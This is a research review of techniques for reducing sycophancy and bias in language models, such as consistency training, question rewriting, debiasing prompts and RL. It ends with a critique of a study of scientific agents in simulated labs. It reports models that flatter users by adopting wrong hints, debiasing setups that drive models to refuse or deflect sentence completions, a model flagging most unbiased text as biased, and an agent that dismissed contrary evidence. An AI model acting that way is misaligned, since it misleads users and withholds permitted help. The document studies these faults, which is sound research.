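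| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question with opinion | 62.8% |
| With an instruction to answer in an unbiased way | 71.7% |
| Rewritten question, with the original kept | 74.5% |
| Rewritten question only | 80.3% |
| Question that never had an opinion | 82.0% |

Rewriting removed nearly all of the loss, while the instruction removed less than half. When the opinion was wrong, the instructed model scored 38%, compared with 82% without an opinion. Asking it to think step by step gave worse results than the plain prompt. Removing the hint from the model's input evidently helped, since accuracy fell again when the original question stayed in the prompt.

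Rewriting requires an extra response for every question, and it fails if the model deletes something important. BCT achieves a similar separation with extra computation only during training. Weston and Sukhbaatar suggested fine-tuning a model to give the improved answers to the original questions, which is close to what BCT does. None of the training studies in this section compared its method with rewriting, so it is unclear which works better on the same model. This could easily differ for current models, which should be much better at rewriting questions than a model from 2023.

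### Favoured answer letters

Rewriting can't remove a preference for a particular answer letter, because the letters are part of the question. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Beyond Bias*, studied this preference in Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, which has 14,042 four-option questions from 57 subjects. They used *counterfactual prompting*, in which they asked the model about each option separately, for instance "do you believe choice B is most correct?", and selected the option with the highest probability of "Yes".

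Asked this way, the model strongly favoured C. The preference grew stronger when the model first reasoned step by step about the whole question. It then answered C almost every time and never D, although the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters. Moore and colleagues suspect that the model settles on an option early and then argues for it, much like a person with confirmation bias.

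The proposed remedy, APriCoT, has the model reason about each option separately before asking it about that option. With no option singled out in advance, the model's answers were spread across the options almost as evenly as the correct answers. Accuracy was 42.79% with APriCoT, compared with 37.96% with counterfactual prompting alone and 35.56% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

These scores are low for a test on which guessing gets 25%, and the limit of 100 tokens for reasoning may have cut off many useful arguments, so the experiment is weak evidence against step-by-step reasoning in general. APriCoT also takes a lot of computation, since the researchers sampled ten chains of reasoning for each option, or 40 per question. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) sampled at the same rate and needed 10,000 responses for 250 questions. The method works only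 when the list of options is supplied.

### Prompts and training on the same models

*Making Bias Non-Predictive* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares a prompt warning against bias with supervised fine-tuning on correct reasoning and with reinforcement learning. The tests used two small Qwen3 models, which reasoned before answering. Each question had two options, and the main hint was a claim about the majority, such as "90% of people choose X".

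During reinforcement learning, the hint was right half the time. The model received a reward for a correct answer, plus a bonus only if the hint was wrong. It received a penalty for following a wrong hint or for answering incorrectly when the hint was right. Always following the hint or always opposing it would therefore be a poor strategy.

The table shows percent accuracy on 432 questions from subjects that were not in the training set.

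| Model | No hint | Right hint | Wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-1.7B** | 84.3 | 81.4 | 68.3 |
| With a warning | 82.4 | 83.6 | 75.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 52.1 | 55.5 | 59.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 85.1 | 85.2 | 78.4 |
| **Qwen3-4B** | 77.0 | 83.8 | 70.1 |
| With a warning | 75.4 | 73.4 | 64.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0 | 85.2 | 80.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 84.4 | 91.9 | 83.3 |

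Reinforcement learning worked best for both models. The warning helped the smaller model resist wrong hints but hurt the larger one. Supervised fine-tuning helped the larger model but hurt the smaller one, leaving it close to guessing.

Some of these differences may have little to do with hints. On a separate validation set, the warning reduced the 4B model's accuracy on questions without hints from 66.2% to 40.9%, which is worse than guessing between two options. The model may often have failed to give an answer in the required form. The untrained 1.7B model also beat the 4B model on clean questions, which is odd. The largest gain that Wang and colleagues report, 39 points for irrelevant distractions, needs checking. The untrained model's scores for that hint are almost identical in the validation and test sets, even though the two sets contain different questions.

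A model can still answer wrongly when its reasoning mentions the hint. On a question about relativity, the untrained model correctly worked out that moving clocks appear to run slow, but then chose the other option because an "authoritative analysis" recommended it. After supervised fine-tuning, the model wrote that it should not let authority influence its judgement, but it chose the same wrong option without reasoning about the physics. In a sample of 50 responses, 89% contained such statements, but only 12% used relevant knowledge.

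Larger reasoning models can make the same kind of error. In an example from Wang and colleagues, OpenAI's o1 correctly answered that the Great Wall of China can't be seen from space with the naked eye, then changed its answer when told of a made-up consensus. *Lie to Me* (2026) tests reasoning models with six kinds of hint, including the opinion of a Stanford professor and an answer supposedly taken from a stolen key. Its hints are more explicit than those in an earlier study, which may make models follow and mention them more often. This makes rates from differently worded tests hard to compare.

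### Newer forms of consistency training

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applied BCT to newer models from Google. It also introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which trains a model so that the numbers it computes internally as it processes the prompt are nearly the same with the hint as without it.

The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model did not choose the user's wrong suggestion, followed by accuracy on clean questions.

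| Model | Untrained | BCT | ACT | Clean accuracy, untrained | Clean accuracy, BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 61.0 | 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 76.9 | 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 65.9 | 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 81.4 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 90.3 | 89.1 |

The gains were about 10 to 15 points for the Gemma models but at most 3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already resisted most suggestions. The researchers switched off Gemini's thinking mode, so this result doesn't show how BCT would affect a model that reasons at length.

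Using the model's own current answers was important. When Irpan and colleagues instead trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from the older GPT-3.5-Turbo, its clean accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4% and it followed wrong suggestions more often than before training.

The team also copied activations from the clean prompt into Gemma 2 2B while it processed the hinted one. This raised resistance from 49% to 86% without changing the weights, far more than either kind of training. But the procedure requires the clean prompt, and anyone who has it could give the model that prompt instead.

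In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) instead matched the model's attention, the weight it gives to each part of the text. Averaged over five open models, this reduced the biased reasoning rate to about 2% of its original value, a substantially larger reduction than BCT achieved.

Later tests by another team suggest that such results depend heavily on where the hint appears. Gupta, Zhang and Jin trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with four methods, including BCT, ACT and attention matching (*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, 2026). Every training hint came before the question. Each method removed at least 80% of the hints' effect when test hints also came before the question, but ACT and attention matching removed only 14–28% when test hints came after the answer options.

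Using BCT with training hints at several positions, as Chua and colleagues had done, made it effective against hints at the end of the prompt as well, but in Llama it halved the benefit for hints at the beginning. Gupta and colleagues found that a few of the model's attention components still accounted for most of the remaining errors. Resetting these components to the values they had without the hint corrected 60–91% of the errors, so training had weakened the mechanism without removing it.

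### When the hint is right

A user's opinion is sometimes good evidence. Suppose a user picks the right one of four options 70% of the time and each wrong one 10% of the time. The user is then seven times as likely to pick an option when it is right as when it is wrong, so the choice provides 8.5 decibans of evidence. If the user picks at random, the choice provides no evidence. The hints in BCT are random, so a perfect reasoner would learn to ignore them in training but should still take a knowledgeable user's opinion into account elsewhere.

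Gupta and colleagues tested whether trained models make this distinction. They took questions that a model answered wrongly without a hint and added either a correct or an incorrect hint before the options. Before training, the models followed each kind of hint on more than half of the questions. After training, they followed both kinds far less often, and the two drops differed by at most 7 percentage points. Gupta and colleagues also cite a study in which two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models agreed less often with correct users after training similar to BCT.

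Nothing in the prompt indicated the user's expertise, so these models had no basis for trusting some hints over others. But they could have checked the suggested answer against what they had learned in training, and right answers should pass that check more often than wrong ones. Wang and colleagues' results give some hope that reinforcement learning can teach this. In their 4B model, right hints raised accuracy by 6.8 points before training and wrong ones lowered it by 6.9. After training, right hints raised it by 7.5 points and wrong ones lowered it by only 1.1. The 1.7B model did not learn the same thing. After training, right hints made almost no difference to its accuracy, while wrong ones still lowered it by 6.7 points, compared with 16 before.

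The training data needed a balance of right and wrong hints. When Wang and colleagues trained the 4B model only on wrong hints, the share of answers that stayed the same rose from 64% to 84% under a wrong hint but fell from 90% to 71% under a right one. The drop occurred because the model had learned to reject hints without evaluating them.

### Errors in the clean answer

One objection to BCT is that it trains a model to repeat its own answers, including the wrong ones. In 239 of Gupta and colleagues' 1,213 training questions, the hint named the correct answer. The target answer differed from the hint in 144 of these questions for Gemma and 114 for Llama, so in those cases training taught the models to reject a correct hint in favour of their own wrong answer.

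The objection is right about what BCT can achieve. If a model answers 63% of questions correctly without hints, perfect consistency gives it 63% accuracy on the same questions with hints. Rewriting the question has the same limit, because neither method corrects a false belief that the model holds even without a hint.

There is less evidence that BCT makes those errors more common. In Irpan and colleagues' experiments, clean accuracy rose slightly in all four Gemma models and fell by 1.2 points in Gemini 2.5 Flash. They acknowledge that consistency methods assume a model behaves well on clean prompts, and that one that doesn't could become consistently bad. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani examined that risk by applying seven consistency methods to 108 models deliberately given faults, and the outcomes varied greatly. Gupta and colleagues report that models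 that were already sycophantic became more so. A developer should therefore check a model's clean answers before using them as targets.

A developer who knows the correct answers can use them to remove bad targets, but the trained model won't necessarily judge hints well. Gupta and colleagues tried a version of BCT that kept correct targets, replaced wrong ones when the hint was right, and dropped the rest. The model lost less of its responsiveness to correct hints, but it also became worse at resisting wrong ones.

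Reinforcement learning can reward the correct answer directly, and it raised the 4B model's clean accuracy from 77.0% to 84.4%. It also helped on two other sets of questions, though unevenly. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, accuracy when the prompt cited an authority for a wrong answer rose from 26.5% to 43.0%. Accuracy without a hint was 85.0%, so the trained model still missed many questions that it could answer correctly without one.

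## Instructions to avoid bias in judgement and stereotype questions

A stereotype can mislead a model much as a user's hint can, but editing the question can't remove it because the model learned it in training. Researchers have tried telling models to avoid bias, having them revise their answers, and fine-tuning them. Prompting has mostly worked better than fine-tuning, but the fine-tuning in these comparisons was either very small in scale or poorly matched to the test, and some of the scores rise when a model declines to answer.

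### Questions that the text does not settle

Raj and colleagues give an example from BBQ, a benchmark of questions about social stereotypes. A board meeting can't start on time because a man and a woman are late, and the question is which of them was the secretary. The options are the man, the woman and "not enough information". The text doesn't mention either person's job, so the last option is correct.

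The text fits both possibilities equally well, so it provides 0 decibans of evidence about who the secretary was. From the prior belief that most secretaries are women, a careful reasoner could say that the woman is more likely to be the secretary, but stating that she was the secretary claims more than the evidence supports. Ambiguous questions therefore test whether a model keeps to the evidence as well as whether it is fair.

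BBQ also has disambiguated questions, in which the text supplies the missing fact. They are a necessary check, because a model could get every ambiguous question right by always answering "not enough information".

Accuracy on the ambiguous questions counts only the answers that say the matter can't be determined. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also subtracts the share of answers that go against the stereotype from the share that follow it. This report calls the difference the stereotype gap. *BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a "bias-free score", which counts every answer except the stereotyped ones. The table applies all three scores to four imaginary models that each answer 100 questions.

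| Stereotyped / opposite / undetermined answers | Accuracy | Stereotype gap | Bias-free score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 / 20 / 50 | 50% | 10% | 70% |
| 50 / 50 / 0 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 0 / 100 / 0 | 0% | −100% | 100% |
| 0 / 0 / 100 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Only the fourth model's answers follow the evidence. The second model has an equally good stereotype gap but guesses every time, and the third has an equally good bias-free score but always picks the answer that contradicts the stereotype.

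### The same procedures as prompt, training and revision

Raj and colleagues adapted five procedures from a 2012 programme by the psychologist Patricia Devine and colleagues, which helped people break habits of prejudice. The model can replace a stereotype with a better-founded statement, imagine a person who contradicts it, look for facts about the individual, take that person's perspective, or recall a good experience with a member of the group. Looking for facts is the closest to scientific reasoning. Some of the others involve made-up evidence, such as a training response that describes a memory of working with a colleague the model never had.

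The researchers compared prompting, fine-tuning and self-revision with these procedures in Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.5 27B. They tested the models on BBQ and four other benchmarks, which measure whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences or links pronouns to jobs by gender.

Scoring the two kinds of BBQ question separately gives six scores for each model and 18 comparisons in all. The table shows how often each method clearly changed a model's bias, meaning the 95% interval for the change excluded zero. The prompts in these runs listed the steps without a worked example.

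| Method | Less biased | No clear change | More biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure in the prompt | 4 | 11 | 3 |
| Fine-tuning | 2 | 15 | 1 |
| Self-revision | 13 | 4 | 1 |
| Fine-tuning and self-revision | 11 | 6 | 1 |

Revision was responsible for most of the improvement. Raj and colleagues also ranked their methods against eleven earlier ones, averaging over the five benchmarks. Fine-tuning with revision came first for Llama 3.1 8B, and revision alone for the two larger models. On ambiguous BBQ questions, however, an earlier prompting method called Self-Debias came closer to the ideal score than revision did on both larger models. Revision also made Llama 3.3 70B slightly more biased on the disambiguated questions, where the text does give the answer.

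The weak fine-tuning results provide little evidence about what more training could achieve. Each run was short and used only 480 examples, because the researchers set aside a fifth of the 600. The examples were also very different from BBQ questions. In one, a company refuses to promote non-binary employees, and the response explains in three steps why the company's reasoning is wrong. Such examples train a model to argue against a stereotype in the text, but to answer the question about the secretary, it must notice that a fact is missing.

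All five procedures reduced bias by similar amounts on Llama 3.1 8B, so their details may matter less than the warning in every prompt that the text may contain or trigger stereotypes. A useful control would be to ask the model for a second answer with this warning but without any of the procedures.

Some of the low bias scores may come from models that avoid answering. When the prompt included a worked example, all three models scored exactly 0, the ideal score, on both kinds of BBQ question. A model that always answered "not enough information" could score the same. The same prompts overcorrected on one of the sentence benchmarks. An unbiased model would choose the stereotyped sentence half the time, but with these prompts the models chose it only 21% to 25% of the time.

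Evasion is easier to see in an open-ended test, in which Llama 3.1 8B completed 50 sentences and GPT-5.5 graded the results.

| Method | Harm (0–6) | Refusal or deflection (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Self-revision | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Fine-tuning and self-revision | 0.10 | 1.94 |

The top-ranked combination for this model almost eliminated harmful completions, but only because the model almost never completed the sentence. Fine-tuning alone reduced harm as much as revision did, with less deflection.

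Revision roughly doubles the time each answer takes because the model runs twice. The average time rose from 2.7 to 5.5 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 7.2 to 14.6 seconds for Llama 3.3 70B. These times are for outputs of at most 64 tokens, so they don't show how much time revision would add for a model that reasons at length.

### A comparison that prompting won

Xu and colleagues compared four prompting methods with four training methods. One prompt warns the model about a type of bias, and another tells it to think step by step about how to avoid bias. In the third prompting method, the model revises its first answer, and in the fourth, it rewrites the question before answering it.

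The training methods include supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Safe RLHF is a form of reinforcement learning with separate scores for helpfulness and harm. To use a *task vector*, researchers fine-tune a copy of the model to be biased, then subtract the resulting change from the original weights:

θ_new = θ − (θ_biased − θ)

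The table gives the average bias-free score, in percent, for the four models tested with all eight methods. They are Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. FairMT-Bench consists of five-turn conversations with open-ended answers.

| Method | Ambiguous BBQ | FairMT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 69 |
| Warning | 66 | 91 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 81 | 95 |
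| Revised answer | 75 | 87 |
| Rewritten question | 88 | 76 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 56 | 74 |
| DPO | 62 | 74 |
| Safe RLHF | 44 | 60 |
| Task vector | 83 | 74 |

Prompting generally did better than training. The main exception was the task vector, but it lowered accuracy by 11 to 23 points on a reading test and by 13 to 34 points on a test of everyday cause and effect. The other training methods hardly affected accuracy on either test. In a separate experiment with five sizes of Qwen2.5, prompting worked better as the models got larger, while the results of training stayed about the same.

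Xu and colleagues attribute the advantage of prompting to models' tendency to prioritize information in the prompt over information stored in their weights. In their account, a prompt can override a stereotype, whereas training has to alter associations scattered through the model. They did not test this explanation, and the experiment's design suggests simpler ones.

Supervised fine-tuning and DPO trained the models to reverse stereotypes. After a sentence about a physicist getting ready for work, the preferred continuation was "She is a young woman with perfect vision". The physicist sentence supports this no more than it supports the rejected continuation about an older white man with glasses. A model can learn to reverse stereotypes well and still never respond that the evidence is missing.

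The BBQ prompt also listed only the two people and told the model to choose one, so a model that followed the instructions had to guess. Without a debiasing prompt, GPT-4o-mini had a bias-free score of 47%. When Huang and colleagues gave the same model ambiguous BBQ questions with "can't be determined" among the options, it chose that answer 91% of the time. Much of what looked like bias in BiasFreeBench was probably the models following instructions, and the debiasing prompts may have worked largely by giving them a reason not to pick either person.

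BiasFreeBench used only BBQ's ambiguous questions, so it could not detect prompts that make a model refuse too often. *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Model* (Yang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this is a real risk. Llama 2 7B Chat identified bias in BBQ well, but it also labelled more than 90% of unbiased content as biased. A model that makes this error so often can't apply an instruction to avoid bias selectively. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and newer models may well be better at telling biased from unbiased content. Yang and colleagues also found that some question formats lead models to give evasive answers that ignore the context, and they argue that flawed scores may explain part of the apparent success of earlier prompts.

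### Instructions that seem to backfire

Huang and colleagues also tested 30 kinds of judgement bias in GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. In one scenario, a marketing manager must estimate the chance that a new line of eco-friendly cleaning products will succeed. A second version adds a trigger, the news that another company gained market share with a similar line. The model chooses a probability from 0% to 100% in steps of ten.

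The researchers then added an instruction to think carefully, use only objective facts and expected outcomes, and evaluate all options fairly. The table shows accuracy, averaged over the models, with and without this instruction for the three biases where accuracy improved most and the three where it worsened most. The prompts in both columns contain the trigger.

| Bias | Meaning | Without instruction | With instruction |
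|---|---|---|---|
| Illusion of control | Overestimating one's influence on events | 16.5% | 24.2% |
| In-group bias | Favouring one's own group | 44.7% | 51.7% |
| Framing effect | Choosing differently when the same facts are worded differently | 17.7% | 24.3% |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Giving too much weight to immediate rewards | 42.8% | 21.8% |
| Disposition effect | Selling investments that have gained and keeping those that have lost | 82.4% | 62.8% |
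| Mental accounting | Treating money differently depending on its source or purpose | 33.4% | 16.8% |

Across all the judgement biases, the instruction lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. Huang and colleagues suggest that it may interfere with rules of thumb that work well for financial decisions and decisions about the future.

However, "accuracy" here means agreement with the answer the model gave when the trigger was absent, and those control answers appear to come from prompts without the instruction. Suppose a model answers 70% with or without the trigger, and the instruction makes it more cautious, so that it answers 60% in both cases. The trigger has no effect on this model, yet its accuracy falls from 100% to 0%. Adding the instruction to the control prompts would show whether the instruction makes models more susceptible to the triggers.

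The control answer may also be wrong, because another company's success with a similar product is relevant evidence, and a good forecaster should probably raise the estimate a little. The experiment shows that a general instruction to be objective can change a model's answers considerably, but it doesn't show that the new answers are worse.

The largest reported benefit has a similar problem. Models chose the first option in opinion questions 77–79% of the time, and a measure of independence from position improved by 40.5 points in the condition with a debiasing note. But the example prompts for that condition also shuffle the options. Shuffling alone would make a model that always prefers the answer "get better" appear less attached to the first position if the original question listed that answer first. For BBQ, an instruction to avoid stereotypes and say "Unknown" if unsure raised accuracy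 by 5.9 points.

Huang and colleagues also tried *activation steering*, which changes the numbers a model computes internally while leaving its weights fixed. They report that it reduced bias scores by 26–32% and that Llama 3.3 70B kept its other abilities. However, they tested those abilities with much weaker steering, which reduced bias by only 5–9%. Steering in random directions worked about as well as in the learned ones, so the effect may come from disturbing the model in general.

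### Where judgement biases come from

If prompting works better because biases lie deep in the weights, it helps to know which stage of training puts them there. A language model first learns from a huge body of text (*pretraining*) and is then usually fine-tuned on examples of requests and good responses (*instruction tuning*). In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the effects of the two stages by swapping the instruction data of two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They fine-tuned each model separately on each dataset, with three random seeds per combination, and measured 32 biases, 30 of them from the collection of scenarios that Huang and colleagues used.

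Models had clearly more similar biases when they shared pretraining than when they shared instruction data. The researchers grouped the models in each way and calculated a silhouette score, which approaches 1 when the members of a group are much closer to each other than to outsiders and is around 0 when the groups overlap. The score was 0.104 for groups that shared pretraining, 0.028 for groups that shared instruction data, and 0.014 for random groups, so even the groups that shared pretraining overlapped a lot. Pretraining also mattered more than instruction data in versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had fine-tuned.

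"Pretraining" here covers every difference between the base models. OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as in the text they learned from, so the experiment can't show whether a bias comes from that text. All four models are also several years older than current ones.

Instruction tuning still had large effects on some biases. One test measured, on a scale from −1 to 1, how strongly a model's judgement of an argument depends on whether the conclusion is believable. For valid arguments, T5 scored −0.03 before tuning, and its published instruction-tuned version scored 0.50. OLMo scored 0.04 before tuning and −0.32 after. Itzhak and colleagues think such changes occur because tuning brings out tendencies the pretrained model already had. They suggest correcting biases during pretraining, and see instruction data and structured prompts as ways to influence how biases appear in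 a model's answers.

That advice goes somewhat further than the experiment supports. The instruction data came from general collections not designed to remove these biases, so the results show that ordinary fine-tuning leaves much of a model's bias pattern in place. Training aimed at a specific error can do more, as it did for over-reaction in forecasts. A more direct test for stereotypes would fine-tune a model on a mix of ambiguous questions, with "not enough information" as the target answer, and questions that the text does settle. It would then compare that model with the same model without fine-tuning, given a prompt that explains the difference between the two kinds of question.

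## Scientific agents in simulated laboratories: base model against scaffold

An agent doing research may take dozens of steps to reach an answer, and it can mishandle evidence at any of them. In a study published in April 2026, Ríos-García and colleagues examined more than 25,000 runs of such agents. They concluded that the base model (the language model inside the scaffold) largely determines how an agent reasons, that better scaffolds alone cannot fix faults in that reasoning, and that developers should therefore train models on the reasoning process itself. The experiments do not fully support this conclusion. Neither of the two scaffolds they compared kept track of hypotheses, and a later system that does track them improved results considerably without changing any weights.

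### Identifying unknown ions

The runs used Corral, a framework that gives every agent the same tasks, tools and scoring. Of its eight domains, four mostly require the agent to carry out a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation or operating an atomic force microscope. Three require it to form and test hypotheses: identifying ions in a solution, working out a molecule's structure from its spectra, and inferring a hidden circuit from resistance measurements. The eighth, planning the synthesis of a molecule, falls in between.

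In the ion task, the agent receives a solution containing unknown metal ions. It can mix solutions, filter out a precipitate, measure acidity, perform a flame test, or look up the colours of known compounds. A program calculates each result from thermodynamic data. The sample is limited, and a flame test uses a millilitre of it. At the end, the agent submits a list of ions and scores 1 if the list is right and 0 otherwise. The easiest version has three to five candidate ions with distinct chemistry, while the hardest has 15 or more, some of which react alike.

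Suppose adding chloride to a sample produces a white precipitate, and the sample is equally likely to contain silver, lead or mercury(I), but only one of them. The agent has 1.58 bits of uncertainty. Adding more chloride would yield 0 bits of information and waste some of the sample. Adding ammonia would identify the metal, because silver chloride dissolves in it, mercury(I) chloride darkens and lead chloride stays white.

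Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on this task, solving 60% of the easiest problems and 28% of the hardest with the more successful scaffold. GPT-OSS-120B solved 16% and 2%, and GPT-4o solved 6% and 0%.

### Two ways to call a tool

The first scaffold, ReAct, has the model write its reasoning and tool calls as one stream of text, with tags marking each part. The second uses the structured tool calls built into the model's programming interface. Both run the same basic loop, so they differ mainly in the format of the model's output.

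The table averages the published scores over all 17 combinations of domain and difficulty, counting each combination equally.

| Model | ReAct | Structured tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4% | 32% |

The choice of scaffold made little difference to the first two models but a large difference to GPT-OSS-120B. On the surface-construction task, that model failed every run with ReAct and solved every run with structured calls, probably because of formatting errors. It produced malformed responses in 41% of its runs, compared with 0.5% for Claude, and common errors included missing tags in ReAct. The scaffold also changed the ranking of the models, since GPT-OSS-120B was far behind GPT-4o with ReAct but ahead of it with structured calls.

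In the three hypothesis-driven domains, Claude scored 48% with ReAct and 37% with structured calls, a difference its overall averages obscure. On the medium version of the ion task, the scores were 46% and 22%. With ReAct, the model writes out its reasoning before each action, which may have helped, but the study did not test this.

### From traces to graphs

Ríos-García and colleagues studied how the agents reasoned by turning their *traces*, the full records of messages, tool calls and results, into graphs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 built the graphs in two passes. It first read overlapping windows of 20 messages and labelled each step as a hypothesis, a test and so on, with a supporting quotation. It then drew arrows between the steps, for example from a hypothesis to the test meant to check it, or from an old hypothesis to its revision. A program searched the finished graphs for patterns such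 as untested claims (hypotheses with no arrow to a test) and ignored evidence (evidence with no arrow to a judgement or hypothesis).

In one trace, Claude ignored evidence it had requested. It asked for molecules with the formula C₁₈H₁₄O₂ and received a list of 20 that included the correct answer. It remarked that the list contained several candidates, then guessed structures one at a time without using the list. In another trace, Claude simulated the spectrum of its proposed molecule and saw a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum had one from three. It wrote that its proposal must be wrong, but later blamed the simulation and submitted the same molecule.

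| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| Agent ignored some evidence | 68% |
| Agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| Agent stated a hypothesis it never tested | 53% |
| Agent revised a belief after a refutation | 26% |
| Agent used several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

The first figure may overstate the problem, because a single unused result puts a trace in this category. An agent that used each result with a probability of 95%, independently, would still ignore at least one of 20 results in 64% of traces. Agents are also right to ignore some results, such as a list of files that turns out to be irrelevant. GPT-OSS-120B ignored evidence in only 35% of its traces, compared with 81% for Claude, yet it solved far fewer tasks.

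The missing updates are more worrying, but an agent whose first hypothesis is right has no reason to revise it, and one that changes its mind without writing so leaves no update in the graph. The rate of revision after a refutation comes closer to measuring a scientific skill. It was 41% of traces for Claude, 21% for GPT-4o and 13% for GPT-OSS-120B, according to the paper's detailed table. A passage in the same appendix gives 4% for Claude and 1% for GPT-4o, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The overall rate of 26% is consistent with the table.

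The graphs cover only a sample of the runs, apparently 626 traces, all from ReAct, which the team chose because its traces contain explicit reasoning. The rates therefore can't show whether the same patterns occur with structured tool calls, let alone with a scaffold designed to prevent them. But two experts marked behaviours by hand in 773 traces from Claude and GPT-4o with both scaffolds, and some differences between the scaffolds were large. For example, they counted 240 statements of a plan in Claude's ReAct traces and 34 in those with structured tool calls.

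### How far the annotators agreed

Three experts checked the labels and arrows in 25 traces. They agreed with one another 92.6% of the time and with the labelling model 95.7% of the time. However, they approved nearly everything, so most of this agreement would have occurred even if each had picked the few items to reject at random. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

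Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two of the experts agreed on 92.1% of the labels, but chance alone would have produced about 92.2% agreement, given how often each approved a label. Their kappa was −0.014, and the average over all pairs of experts was 0.067.

Ríos-García and colleagues prefer a version of kappa that sets chance agreement at 50%, which gives 0.853. They are right that ordinary kappa comes out too low when one answer dominates, but a value near zero still means that when one expert found an error, the others usually didn't find the same one. The experts also judged labels the model had already assigned, which is easier than labelling a trace from scratch, and they may not have noticed labels the model had left out. The labels are probably good enough to reveal large differences, but the exact percentages are less certain than they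 seem from the 95.7% figure.

### What the variance shares measure

The paper's main evidence against scaffolds is that the base model accounts for 41.4% of the explained variation in success and the scaffold for 1.5%. The larger figure comes from a separate set of multiple-choice questions. For each domain, experts wrote 20 to 29 questions that required reasoning, along with others that tested knowledge. The team then used *item response theory*, a method from educational testing, to estimate each model's ability. The probability of a correct answer is

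p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and one whose ability is a point higher has a 73% chance.

The team then predicted success in the laboratory tasks from these abilities, the task, the scaffold and how detailed the tool descriptions were. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4%, the domain and its difficulty level for 30.1%, and the detail of the tool descriptions for 0.1%.

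These shares of variance depend on which models and scaffolds an experiment compares. Suppose three models have effects of −1, 0 and +1 on a score, and two scaffolds have effects of −0.15 and +0.15. The scaffold then accounts for 3% of the variance across the six combinations. If the models' effects were −0.2, 0 and +0.2 instead, the same two scaffolds would account for 46%. The study compared a model from 2024 with much stronger ones from 2025, but its two scaffolds were very similar, so the model was likely to account for a large share and the scaffold for a small one.

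The analysis also assumes that the scaffold has the same average effect on all three language models. The team fitted eight versions of the statistical model, some of which let the scaffold's effect vary between domains or difficulty levels, but none let it vary between language models. The analysis therefore can't directly represent the main scaffold effect in the data, which is that structured calls greatly improved GPT-OSS-120B's performance and did little for the other two.

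With only three models, an apparent effect of the ability scores could come from any other difference between the models, including how reliably they format a tool call. Claude answered 70% of the reasoning questions about ions correctly and GPT-OSS-120B answered 60%, but Claude solved nearly four times as many of the easiest ion problems. Success on those problems evidently depended on more than the ability to answer such questions.

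### Replaying part of a successful run

Ríos-García and colleagues also tested whether agents do better when they continue an investigation that has already been started. They put the first steps of an earlier successful run into the new agent's conversation and repeated every tool call in those steps, so that the laboratory was in the matching state. They tried supplying the first step, the first two steps, all but the last two, and all but the last. As a control, they did the same with failed runs.

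In routine work, such as training a model to predict the properties of materials, giving the agent one or two successful steps was enough to raise its success rate above normal. In ion identification, spectroscopy and synthesis planning, success rose only when the agent received nearly all of a successful run. When the agent received late steps from failed runs, success fell to 12% or less in the ion and spectroscopy tasks. The agents evidently had trouble abandoning a line of reasoning once it was in their conversation, even one they had not produced.

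The paper calls this an extreme form of scaffolding, but a scaffold usually provides a method for handling the next result, while a replayed step contains only one agent's actions on one problem. The first two steps of an ion analysis may only involve reading the list of reagents. It is unsurprising that these steps help little and that a nearly complete solution helps a lot. The abstract also reports that the faulty reasoning patterns persist after such help, but the published results for these runs are success rates, not counts of ignored evidence or missing updates.

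The same runs allowed a test of reliability. *Pass^k* is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts, whereas the more common *pass@k* is the probability that it succeeds at least once. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, then

pass^k = p^k and pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent with a 50% chance of success on each attempt has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts but only a 3% chance of succeeding all five times. For ion identification and spectroscopy, the probability that all k attempts succeed (pass^k) fell below 5% within four to six attempts, and replaying early successful steps hardly slowed the decline.

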